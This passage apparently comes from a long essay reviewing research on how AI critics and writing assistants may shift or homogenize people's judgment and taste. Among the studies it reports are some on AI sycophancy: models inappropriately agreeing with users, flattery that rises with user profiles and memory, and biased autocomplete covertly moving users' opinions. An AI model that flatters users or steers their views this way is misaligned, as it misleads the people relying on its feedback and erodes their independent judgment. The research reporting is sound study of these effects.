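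Similar judgments matter more for drift than similar metaphors. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. The low correlation with human scores counts less against the AI reviewers than it may seem to, because human reviewers barely agree among themselves. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. The models' agreement with each other is more notable. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports the same pattern for legal reasoning, where three model judges agreed with each other far more than human annotators did.

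Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. They also found that models' ratings matched the human average less well when people disagreed about an answer. This is partly because an average of conflicting opinions is harder to predict. But these are questions of taste, where a shared critic could do the most to make people's opinions more alike.

The criticism that authors receive already shows some convergence. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured how many problems two reviewers of the same paper both raised, as a share of the shorter list. At ICLR, the average rose from 12.0 per cent in the 2026 reviews to 21.3 per cent in the 2027 reviews. The number of new problems that a third reviewer added fell from 6.12 to 5.46. In the same two years, pairs of reviews that detection software flagged as AI-generated or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points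 more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. To check whether a shared writing style could explain this, Gusev had a model rewrite old human reviews while keeping their points. Overlap rose by less than one percentage point.

Most problems still appear in only one review, and people notice many that models miss. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that three AI reviewers together raised 46.3 per cent of the points that human reviewers had made about papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A writer who replaced all her readers with assistants would lose many of the comments that only people would have made.

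### A preference for model-written text

Models also tend to choose text that a model wrote. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, scientific papers and films. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Each model picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, whereas human judges picked them 36 per cent of the time.

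Żatuchin found that the models' extra preference for their own writing was 1.9 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they seemed to share a preference for model-written text in general. These models are now old, and many of their choices depended on which description came first. But other studies have found similar preferences. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that model judges systematically favoured AI-written stories even though nothing identified the author, while human judges did not. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models preferred résumés they had generated to equivalent ones written by people, and that this preference was stronger in larger models.

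*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) offers one possible explanation from earlier research, that models give higher ratings to text they find more predictable, whoever wrote it. If so, a writer who revises until the assistant approves will tend to remove her least predictable sentences, some of which may be her best.

Baumann and colleagues ran a fast version of this process. They gave a language model a scientific paper and an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper to score better without adding any new science. The AI reviewers raised their scores by 0.45 points on average, and the rewritten papers were 6.5 per cent more similar to each other than the originals were. A person revising her own paper could ignore the advice or follow it in her own way, so the effect on her writing would probably be smaller.

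### How often assistants flatter

The reviewing tests show how models judge a stranger's work, but when people ask an assistant for criticism, it is usually clear that the work is their own. Some models praise generously even when the work is a stranger's. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews by Meta's Llama, 16 of 50 by OpenAI's GPT and 44 of 192 by people.

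*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested flattery of the user directly, using 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing when it should not, including messages about the user's own work. Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, and some Claude models were close to zero. This range shows that the choice of assistant matters a great deal, but because the messages were meant to provoke flattery, the rates do not show how often assistants flatter in ordinary use.

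The average rate also varied with the user's manner. It was 34.2 per cent when the message suggested that the user did not want to hear disagreement, and 14.0 per cent when the user seemed open to it. A writer who sounds defensive about a chapter may therefore get less criticism than it needs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only modest support for a common explanation of sycophancy, that companies train models on people's choices between pairs of answers and people choose the flattering one. In three collections of such choices, people preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. When they preferred the more agreeable answer, agreement was often right.

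### What memory adds

An assistant that someone has used for years may know a lot about them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 messages. The researchers then gave several models a profile based on each student's conversations and asked the models for advice on personal disputes. Overly agreeable advice increased by 45 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 33 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly with GPT 5.1.

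Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect with invented users. Putting a short profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the user.

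Jain and colleagues also tested whether models adopt a user's view of the world, which is different from agreeing with the user. They asked two models to explain political topics, and the students rated how well the explanations reflected their own views. Explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer what those views were. One model inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71 per cent of students and the other for 45 per cent. An assistant could presumably infer a person's views more easily after reading five years of their drafts.

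Memory may therefore make an assistant acting as a critic more likely to mirror its users, as described earlier. Users would then remain more different from one another but get less criticism that could change their minds.

Personalization can also narrow a person's range. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose for each of 1,000 people between pairs of Facebook pages that the person already followed. Without information about the person, it tended to choose the more popular page. With a profile, it did this less often, but its choices covered a narrower range of topics. In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts, and AI agents chose for them from the same lists. Agents with a profile again made less varied choices than agents without one, although their choices were more distinctive than people's own. Matz told CBS News (*AI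 could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, 2026) that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences".

These agents made choices for people and did not act as critics. But a critic with the same habit might encourage a writer known for melancholy stories to write more of them and discourage her one attempt at a farce. She would stay different from other writers but become more like her past self. The model of repeated advice leaves out this possibility because it represents her taste as a single number.

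### When the assistant changes

Successive models behind one assistant can have sharply different standards. Guo gave the same papers and instructions to successive versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's model line. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, put 82 per cent of the papers on the accept side of the scale. The next four versions, the last from September, put 46, 54, 17 and 12 per cent there, compared with 31 per cent for human reviewers. On a random sample of 183 papers, the share fell from 62 per cent with Opus 4.6 to 10 per cent with Opus 5.5, and no paper moved up. An earlier and a later Gemini model differed by about as much.

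The direction of any drift could therefore reverse within a year. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. Users of those models would have become more lenient, but users of Opus 5.5 would become more severe.

Guo found that the change was mostly in leniency. On 57 papers, the two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. But the content of the criticism also changed. Opus 4.6 discussed novelty in 18 per cent of its reviews, and later Claude models did so in 46 to 83 per cent. When Guo had a model restate the critiques in a neutral format, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and those from Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another model checked a sample and found support in the paper for 83 per cent of the newer version's complaints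 and 87 per cent of the older one's, so most of the extra complaints had a basis in the papers.

Users may not be able to correct for this with instructions. When Guo told both versions that about 30 per cent of papers are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92 per cent and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12 per cent. How strictly a model judges can also depend on the app it runs in. Replacing the standing instructions in Anthropic's coding app with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate from 82 to 57 per cent.

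Frequent updates might also limit how far a user follows any one version. Anthropic released these five versions about eight weeks apart on average. With the invented numbers used earlier and one critique a week, the writer would move only about a fifth of the way to each version's resting point before the next version replaced it.

### Whether the user's own standards follow

Tests of models can show what an assistant rewards and how far it adjusts its feedback to suit the user, but not how far the user's judgment moves in response, which is the fraction a in the model of repeated advice. A strict critic might make her stricter, or she might decide that it complains about everything and stop listening. Flattery might lower her standards, or she might learn to discount it.

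People do not always follow an AI system's guidance. In Matz and colleagues' second study, some participants browsed lists that ChatGPT had sorted, either for people in general or for them personally. Their choices were about as varied and distinctive as those of people who saw the lists in random order. But a sorted list is a much weaker influence than a critique with reasons, and each participant used it only once.

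Gusev's study contains a possible sign that people's own judgments are changing. Overlap between pairs of reviews that the software had not flagged also rose, from 10.8 per cent in 2026 to 14.5 per cent in 2027. Reviewers might have learned from the models which problems matter and begun to notice them without help. They might equally have asked a model to find the problems and then written the reviews in their own words, which the software could not detect.

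## Experiments with a single exposure to AI help

Randomized experiments can show whether people's own judgment follows that of an AI system. Researchers choose at random who uses the system, so differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect who likes using AI. Most of these experiments take less than an hour. They provide good evidence about whether people's judgment moves and in which direction, but little about where it would settle after five years.

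### How a biased system changes later judgments

Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder and half were happier, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

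The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these 5,000 answers. It classed 65 per cent of new sets as more sad, exaggerating a slight human bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained the system on accurate answers with the same 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, it classed every set as more sad.

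Finally, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and showed almost no bias, answering "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more sets with the system. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the system's answer and could change their own. When the system disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. The most important measurement is their first answer, which they gave before seeing the system's answer for that set. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7 per cent over the first 50 sets to 61.4 per cent over the last 50.

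Yaniv's experiment with historical dates did not test for this carry-over. People's own judgments had moved about three quarters of the way from their starting point to the system's. In the model of repeated advice, with no other influences, a pull of about 0.5 per cent per trial would produce that shift. The pull on the writer could be very different, because she has reasons for her opinion of a page, whereas few people have reasons for a half-second impression of 12 faces.

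In a parallel experiment, participants saw other people's answers instead of the system's, and their first answers did not change significantly. This comparison is not quite fair, because only about 55 per cent of those answers were "more sad", so participants had less bias to learn. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more groups of 50, falsely telling one that the system's answers came from a person and the other that people's answers came from an AI.

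| Real source of the answers | Source participants believed in | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Switched when contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | A person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | A person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

Both the answers and their label affected people. Those who believed they were dealing with an AI deferred to the answers about equally often whether or not an AI had really produced them, but their own judgment shifted much more when it had. How often someone accepts a critic's opinion is therefore a poor guide to how much that opinion changes their own judgment.

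The human answers in the experiment came from many strangers, who were bound to be less consistent than a single AI system. A human editor with firm opinions might pass on her biases just as effectively as an AI system, so the experiment does not show that human critics have little influence.

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether people can learn good judgment in the same way. They had 120 people use three algorithms in turn while estimating what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors. As before, people gave their own estimate first. With the algorithm that overestimated, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 at the start. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In follow-ups, groups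 of 50 each used just one of these two algorithms for a longer period. Both the bias and the improvement were larger and grew over time.

Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was about equal. If the writer makes the same mistake, she will credit her assistant with the improvements in her judgment and overlook the biases she picked up from it.

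People can also absorb a bias without receiving any advice. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for photographs of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Participants looked at six faces and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 per cent of the time afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

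### Writing assistants that take a side

The experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) used writing rather than faces or dots. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the others wrote with an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their text. For half of the people with an assistant, the researchers set it to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad. People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue the side it was set to argue.

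Accepting a suggestion took one keystroke, so some people may have followed the assistant out of laziness, and those who finished quickly did follow it more. But even people who spent four to six minutes on their posts tended to favour the assistant's view. A survey afterwards also showed a shift in opinion, with 45 per cent of people who had the favourable assistant saying that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of people who had written alone. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, which researchers usually call small.

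Persuasive arguments may not fully explain the effect. It was present from the first sentence people wrote, whereas persuasion by arguments should have grown as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. The researchers did not ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because doing so might have made them feel committed to those opinions. The study can therefore compare groups but cannot show how any individual changed.

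The same research group addressed this problem in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In one, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not.

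In the other experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. About 30 per cent of its users accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions also shifted toward its position.

Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before they started writing, and their opinions shifted less. Comments on a finished draft are more like that list than like text that appears as the writer types, so they may influence her less than autocomplete would. The researchers also made these assistants one-sided to find out how large the influence could be. An ordinary assistant's opinion of a paragraph will often be more balanced.

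Few participants noticed the assistant's bias or its influence on them. In the social media experiment, only 10 per cent of people whose opinion matched the assistant's said its suggestions were unbalanced. Among people who disagreed with it, 30 per cent said so, but only about 20 per cent thought it had inspired or changed their argument. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the assistant's users in the later research called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Telling people about the bias, whether beforehand or afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their views. Asking the writer whether her assistant has changed her taste would therefore be a poor way to find out.

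### Flattery and confidence

An assistant can also affect judgment by endorsing whatever its user already thinks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this effect in personal disputes, with 2,405 participants. In two of their experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the Reddit users. People who read the endorsement rated themselves 62 per cent more "in the right" than the others did in one experiment and 43 per cent more in the other. They were also 28 and 21 per cent less willing, respectively, to apologize or repair the relationship.

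In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat. The effects were smaller, at 25 per cent for feeling in the right and 10 per cent for willingness to make amends. People may have firmer opinions about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones. If they also have firmer opinions about their own writing, experiments with invented drafts will overestimate how easily a flattering critic can sway people.

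The participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. According to the study's 2025 preprint, it was also less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or their point of view. The equivalent for the writer would be a critique that praises her intentions and never considers how a reader would respond.

These experiments compare flattery with disagreement, so they do not show what people would have thought without AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group with no chatbot. In that study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and which policies to support. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one that the researchers had told to be more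 sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but it did not significantly widen the gap compared with no chatbot.

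Both teams found that people stay closer to their original opinion when the assistant flatters them more. But a flattering assistant can still change someone's mind if it also mentions facts or objections that they hadn't considered. The partly mirroring assistant in the model of repeated advice has the same effect.

The result matters for homogenization because the narrowing was about as large in questions of preference as in questions with a right answer. However, Conlon and Schwardmann measured it in the decision that people had just discussed, so it shows how people respond to advice, not whether they would approach the next decision differently on their own.

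Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering AI, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. People may like some praise but tire of too much. The results probably differ because Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disagreement, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with an extreme amount.

Advice can also make people more confident, whether or not they have good reason to be. In Conlon and Schwardmann's questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot raised both accuracy, by 0.12 standard deviations, and confidence. Confidence also rose on questions of preference, which have no right answer to check it against. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with feedback from a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this study as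 evidence that AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in ways that fit existing beliefs. A writer who becomes more certain about her writing without becoming a better judge of it has less reason to seek a second opinion.

### What remains when the help ends

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports experiments that tested people alone after taking away their AI assistant. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half, chosen at random, could ask GPT-5 for help. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

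These differences are probably overestimates. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. The AI group may therefore have kept more weak participants. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers shrank, with 71 per cent for the AI group and 77 per cent for the other group, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, with 168 people and reading comprehension questions, the AI group got 76 per cent right and skipped 8 per cent, while the other group got 89 per cent right and skipped 1 per cent.

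People who worked alone got more practice, which improves performance on fractions, so the AI may not have damaged any existing skill. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers and could skip problems without penalty, so those who had just lost a tool that did the work for them might reasonably have put in less effort.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of people with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent of the problems, almost the same share as people who had no AI. This is encouraging for the writer, whose requests for criticism are more like requests for hints. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning.

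Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, assigned the kind of help at random and found less encouraging results. In one experiment, 460 people listed unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. For each of three objects, some people saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and others had no help. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute before listing uses for another object without help.

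In this last round, people who had seen ideas were about as original as people who had never had help. People who had seen strategies were less original, and their ideas were more alike, both within each person's own set and between people. The greater similarity between people is less certain, because ideas from different people had been about equally varied in all three groups while the help lasted.

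In a second experiment, 640 people worked on puzzles in which they had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". GPT-4o gave some people the answers and others a set of related words to help them find the answers themselves. On later puzzles without help, accuracy was 10.6 percentage points lower among people who had received related words than among those who had received no help (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who had received the answers did not do significantly worse than those who had received no help.

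The first experiment's results may be due to strategies being easier to reuse than specific ideas. A list of seven uses for a tyre is little help in finding uses for a bottle, but a strategy such as combining the object with something else works for both. If many people apply the same strategies, their ideas may become more alike. Critique of writing often contains similarly general advice, such as starting a scene later or cutting the last line of a paragraph. An assistant's users could all apply the same advice to every page they write for years without consulting the assistant again.

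The explanation doesn't account for the word puzzles, where the related words were specific to each puzzle. Kumar and colleagues point out that guidance took longer to read than answers, so the people who received it may have been more tired by the end. The guidance was also a fixed text read under a time limit, whereas the writer can question her assistant and take as long as she likes.

When people use AI, their work may become more alike, but this similarity may disappear when they stop. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderson and colleagues in which ChatGPT users produced more ideas than a comparison group, but different users' ideas tended to be alike. In Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment, short stories written with the help of AI ideas scored higher for creativity but resembled each other more. Neither result shows that the participants' tastes had changed, just as text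 pasted in from an assistant doesn't show a change in the writer's taste.

### Feedback on people's own work

In most of these experiments, the AI supplied answers, text or opinions. A trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, tested something closer to critique. Thakkar and colleagues built a system that read draft reviews and commented on vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. They offered its feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and they made any changes themselves.

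About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revisions were on average 80 words longer, and researchers who did not know which version was which judged them more informative. Reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions with the papers' authors. This is good evidence that AI criticism can improve how people express their judgments in real work, where the outcome matters to them and others.

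The experiment is weaker evidence that the reviewers became better judges. A reviewer who replaces "the experiments are weak" with a list of missing experiments may have already known what was missing. To show learning, the researchers would have to compare how the two groups later reviewed other papers without feedback. The comparison between original and revised reviews also covers only reviewers who chose to revise, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest.

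A meta-analysis of many studies by Kaliisa and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in learning performance between students who received feedback from AI and those who received it from people. This is a reason not to assume that the writer would have learned more from a human teacher. It does not prove that the two kinds of feedback are equally good, because varied results across studies can hide differences in either direction.

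### Why minutes cannot be multiplied into years

Suppose an experiment found that one session with an assistant raises a writer's standard by 0.1 points on a 10-point scale. If she has one session a week, she will have about 260 in five years. Multiplying gives a rise of 26 points, which is impossible on this scale.

One thing missing from the calculation is forgetting. Let e be the shift from one session and r the share of any accumulated shift that survives until the next. Right after her nth session, her total shift is:

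total shift = e(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If nothing survives the week (r = 0), she is never more than 0.1 points above her old standard, even after five years (260 sessions). If half survives, the total levels off at 0.2 points, and if 90 per cent survives, it levels off at 1 point. If 99 per cent survives, she has moved 9.3 points after five years. It would be hard to tell 90 per cent from 99 per cent in an experiment, but the effects after five years differ by a factor of nine.

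The formula also assumes that every session has the same effect. In the experiment with faces, the share of "more sad" answers rose by about 2 percentage points with each block of 50 sets. If it kept rising at that rate, people would call every set "more sad" after about 900 more sets. If people stopped at the system's own level of bias, the share would rise by only about 4 more points. Six blocks are too few to show which would happen, and the participants might also have noticed the bias and started to resist it.

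Experience could change the size of the effect in either direction. Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice did more to bring people closer together if they used AI at least weekly. They suggest that regular users have learned to allow for flattery and pick out the useful information in the advice. By contrast, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* suggests that reliance could reinforce itself. When an AI finishes tasks in seconds, working alone starts to feel slow, so people are more likely to ask the AI next time, and working alone then feels even slower.

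The participants also had less at stake than the writer. Jakesch and colleagues paid people $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and nobody's career depended on the result. The writer cares about her pages, so she might study the assistant's comments more closely or defend her own opinions harder. Between sessions, her other influences could also undo some of the shift.

The long-term effect could still be large, because an experiment with a single exposure can miss effects that take months to appear, such as a gradual loss of interest in other people's opinions. Glickman and Sharot say that researchers still need to test whether the bias they found persists, and the experiments with fractions and reading tested people only immediately after they lost access to the AI. To estimate r, researchers would have to retest people without the AI after a gap as long as the one between their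 usual sessions, whereas Kumar and colleagues used a one-minute gap in which people played Snake.

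## Studies lasting from days to a semester

A few research teams have let people use an AI system repeatedly and then tested them days or weeks later. The longest study lasted one semester, which is far less than the writer's five years but long enough to show whether some effects of a single session fade or build up.

### Similar ideas a month later

In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues invited 61 university students to a laboratory on seven consecutive days. Each day, the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and unlimited time to propose new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. Thirty-one students, chosen at random, worked with ChatGPT on days 2 to 6. Everyone worked alone on days 1 and 7, and again about a month later, when they listed uses for a sponge.

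ChatGPT helped while it was available. On day 6, its users' lists averaged 39.8 for novelty, and the other group's lists averaged 14.8. The score adds up the ratings of all the ideas on a list, so longer lists tend to score higher. On day 7, when everyone worked alone, the averages were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to its baseline.

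The results for the test a month later are contradictory. The text reports no significant difference in novelty, and one table is consistent with this, with averages of 2.56 for the former ChatGPT users and 2.40 for the others. But another table puts the former users ahead by 3.69 points and marks the difference as significant (p = 0.038). Neither version suggests that five days of help made anyone less creative.

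The paper's more worrying finding is that the ChatGPT users' lists of uses were more alike than the other group's. Liu and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 while the help lasted and fell to 0.03 on day 7. In the test a month later it was 0.06, with the ChatGPT users at 0.39 and the other group at 0.33.

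The effect was larger after a month than after a day, although an effect that wears off should have shrunk. Chance could explain this, since each student's answers are used in many comparisons, and 61 people provide much less evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. The students may also have used ChatGPT for their own purposes during the month, or learned strategies from it that happened to suit the sponge task.

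Other research gives the finding some support. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that AI use made people's creative work slightly more alike, an effect that may persist after people stop using it. The effect was stronger in tasks that restricted what an answer could be about than in open-ended ones such as listing uses for an object. The sponge task was open-ended, so people who write to a fixed brief may converge more than its participants did.

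These results concern the ideas people produce. Liu and colleagues also included one measure of how well students evaluate ideas. They asked students to pick the most creative idea on their own list, then calculated how far its rating fell below that of the best-rated idea on the list. ChatGPT users chose significantly better on only one of the five days in terms of novelty, and on only one day, a different one, in terms of usefulness. On day 7, the average shortfall in novelty was practically the same for former ChatGPT users (1.03 points) and the other students (0.97).

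Five days with ChatGPT did not noticeably change how well the students recognized their own best idea. However, they had used it to generate ideas, while a writer who receives criticism every day gets far more practice hearing what is good and bad about her work.

### First estimates that move towards the advice

To find out whether an assistant is changing someone's standards, researchers need to record the person's opinion before the assistant gives its own. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, did this in six three-session studies of corporate credit rating, or judging how likely a company is to pay its debts. Participants' initial estimates moved closer to the AI's advice over time.

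The same four researchers described two of the experiments in an early version from 2022, *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* Business students in South Korea rated 30 anonymous companies on a 20-point scale, ten in each session, over about two months. For each company, they studied 18 facts, such as sales and total assets, and gave a rating. They then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. They learned their accuracy only at the end of each session. Good performance could earn them a bonus of about $45 to $90, so they had more at stake than participants in most of the single-session experiments.

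In one experiment, 122 people worked from the 18 facts alone. Within a session, the gap between their initial estimates and the AI's ratings shrank by about 0.04 points with each company they rated. In the other experiment, 135 people also saw each company's rating from the previous year, and the gap grew by about 0.08 points per company. These figures exclude changes between sessions, which the analysis treated separately. The previous year's rating seems to have acted like h in the model of repeated advice, the pull of influences other than the assistant. In the final paper, too, extra information made initial estimates less similar to the AI's, but people followed the AI more readily when that information agreed with it.

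The participants may have been absorbing the AI's standards, or they may just have been getting better at the task. The AI was more accurate than they were, so anyone who improved would have moved closer to it, even someone who ignored its advice and learned only from the scores at the end of each session. Accuracy did rise from session to session, according to *The Confidence Equation*, a summary by the researchers for the Journal of Management Studies. The two early experiments had no group that practised and received scores but never saw the AI's ratings, so they can't separate the two explanations.

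The AI's estimates may also have moved towards the participants', since about half of the participants used a version that took their initial estimates into account. When an assistant learns from a person and the gap between them shrinks, it's impossible to tell from the gap alone which of them has changed. The same problem would arise with the writer if her assistant remembered her earlier drafts.

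Nobody in these studies simply deferred to the AI. In the two early experiments, participants accepted its advice in only about a third of cases and otherwise kept their first estimate. Results were broadly similar for full-time employees. As in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people kept to their own estimates slightly more when the adviser was human.

Credit ratings are an easier case than prose because the participants could find out who had been right. If the writer moves closer to her assistant's opinion of a chapter, she can't check a database to find out whether she has improved.

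### A month of discussing the news

In the study by Rani and colleagues, discussed earlier, people's accuracy just after using AI fell by 15.3 percentage points in a month. The study also measured their accuracy two weeks after they last used AI, and that result is less alarming.

The 67 participants, from the United States and Britain, took part in sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. Each session began with four news items, each a headline with a picture, two of which were fakes made with AI. Participants judged the items alone, then discussed each one with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

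Accuracy rose by an average of 21 points while the chatbot was helping. When people started out wrong, they changed their answer in 81 per cent of conversations. They had good reason to, because the researchers had already removed the items the chatbot misjudged, so it was more reliable in the study than any writer's assistant is.

By the start of each session, at least some of the effect of the last conversation should have worn off. Accuracy on the opening items was 3.4 points higher after two weeks than at the start of the study and 6.8 points lower after four weeks, but neither change was statistically significant. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence within a session caused at least part of the steeper fall just after AI use, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

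The opening items also show that people had not learned to spot fakes on their own, but they had discussed only eight items by the last session, which is very little training.

Straight after AI use, accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had only become readier to believe the news, they should also have got more of the real items right. In the scoring model's terms, they seem to have made more errors as well as become more lenient. But each person judged only a few items per session, and the researchers divided the 49 items among the three sessions, so the later fakes may have been more convincing. A comparison group without a chatbot would have shown whether they were.

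The researchers also looked at whether 21 kinds of chatbot remark were correlated with how well people did alone afterwards. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better (a correlation of 0.29), while those whose chatbot asked how confident they were tended to do worse (−0.42). Because the researchers examined so many kinds of remark and assigned none of them at random, these correlations need to be tested in experiments before they can guide the design of a better critic.

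### Losing help with evaluation

Few long experiments study how people evaluate others' work. *Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest. University students in ten courses reviewed study materials made by other students. For four weeks, software checked each review and prompted the reviewer to improve it if it was too general or not detailed enough. For the next four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 1,625 students to keep receiving these prompts, stop receiving them, get a checklist instead, or get both prompts and checklist.

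PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* reports on the 11,243 reviews from the second period. Students who had lost the prompts wrote shorter reviews that were less relevant to the material and repeated more of their own earlier comments. These students did not spend significantly less time on their reviews. Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students tended to rely on the AI instead of learning from it.

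Four weeks of prompts did not teach students to write equally good reviews alone. Because every student had started with prompts, the experiment does not show that the prompts made them worse at writing reviews. The researchers measured what Trattner calls a Tool-Removal Cost. Students who lost the prompts might still have written better reviews than if they had never had any.

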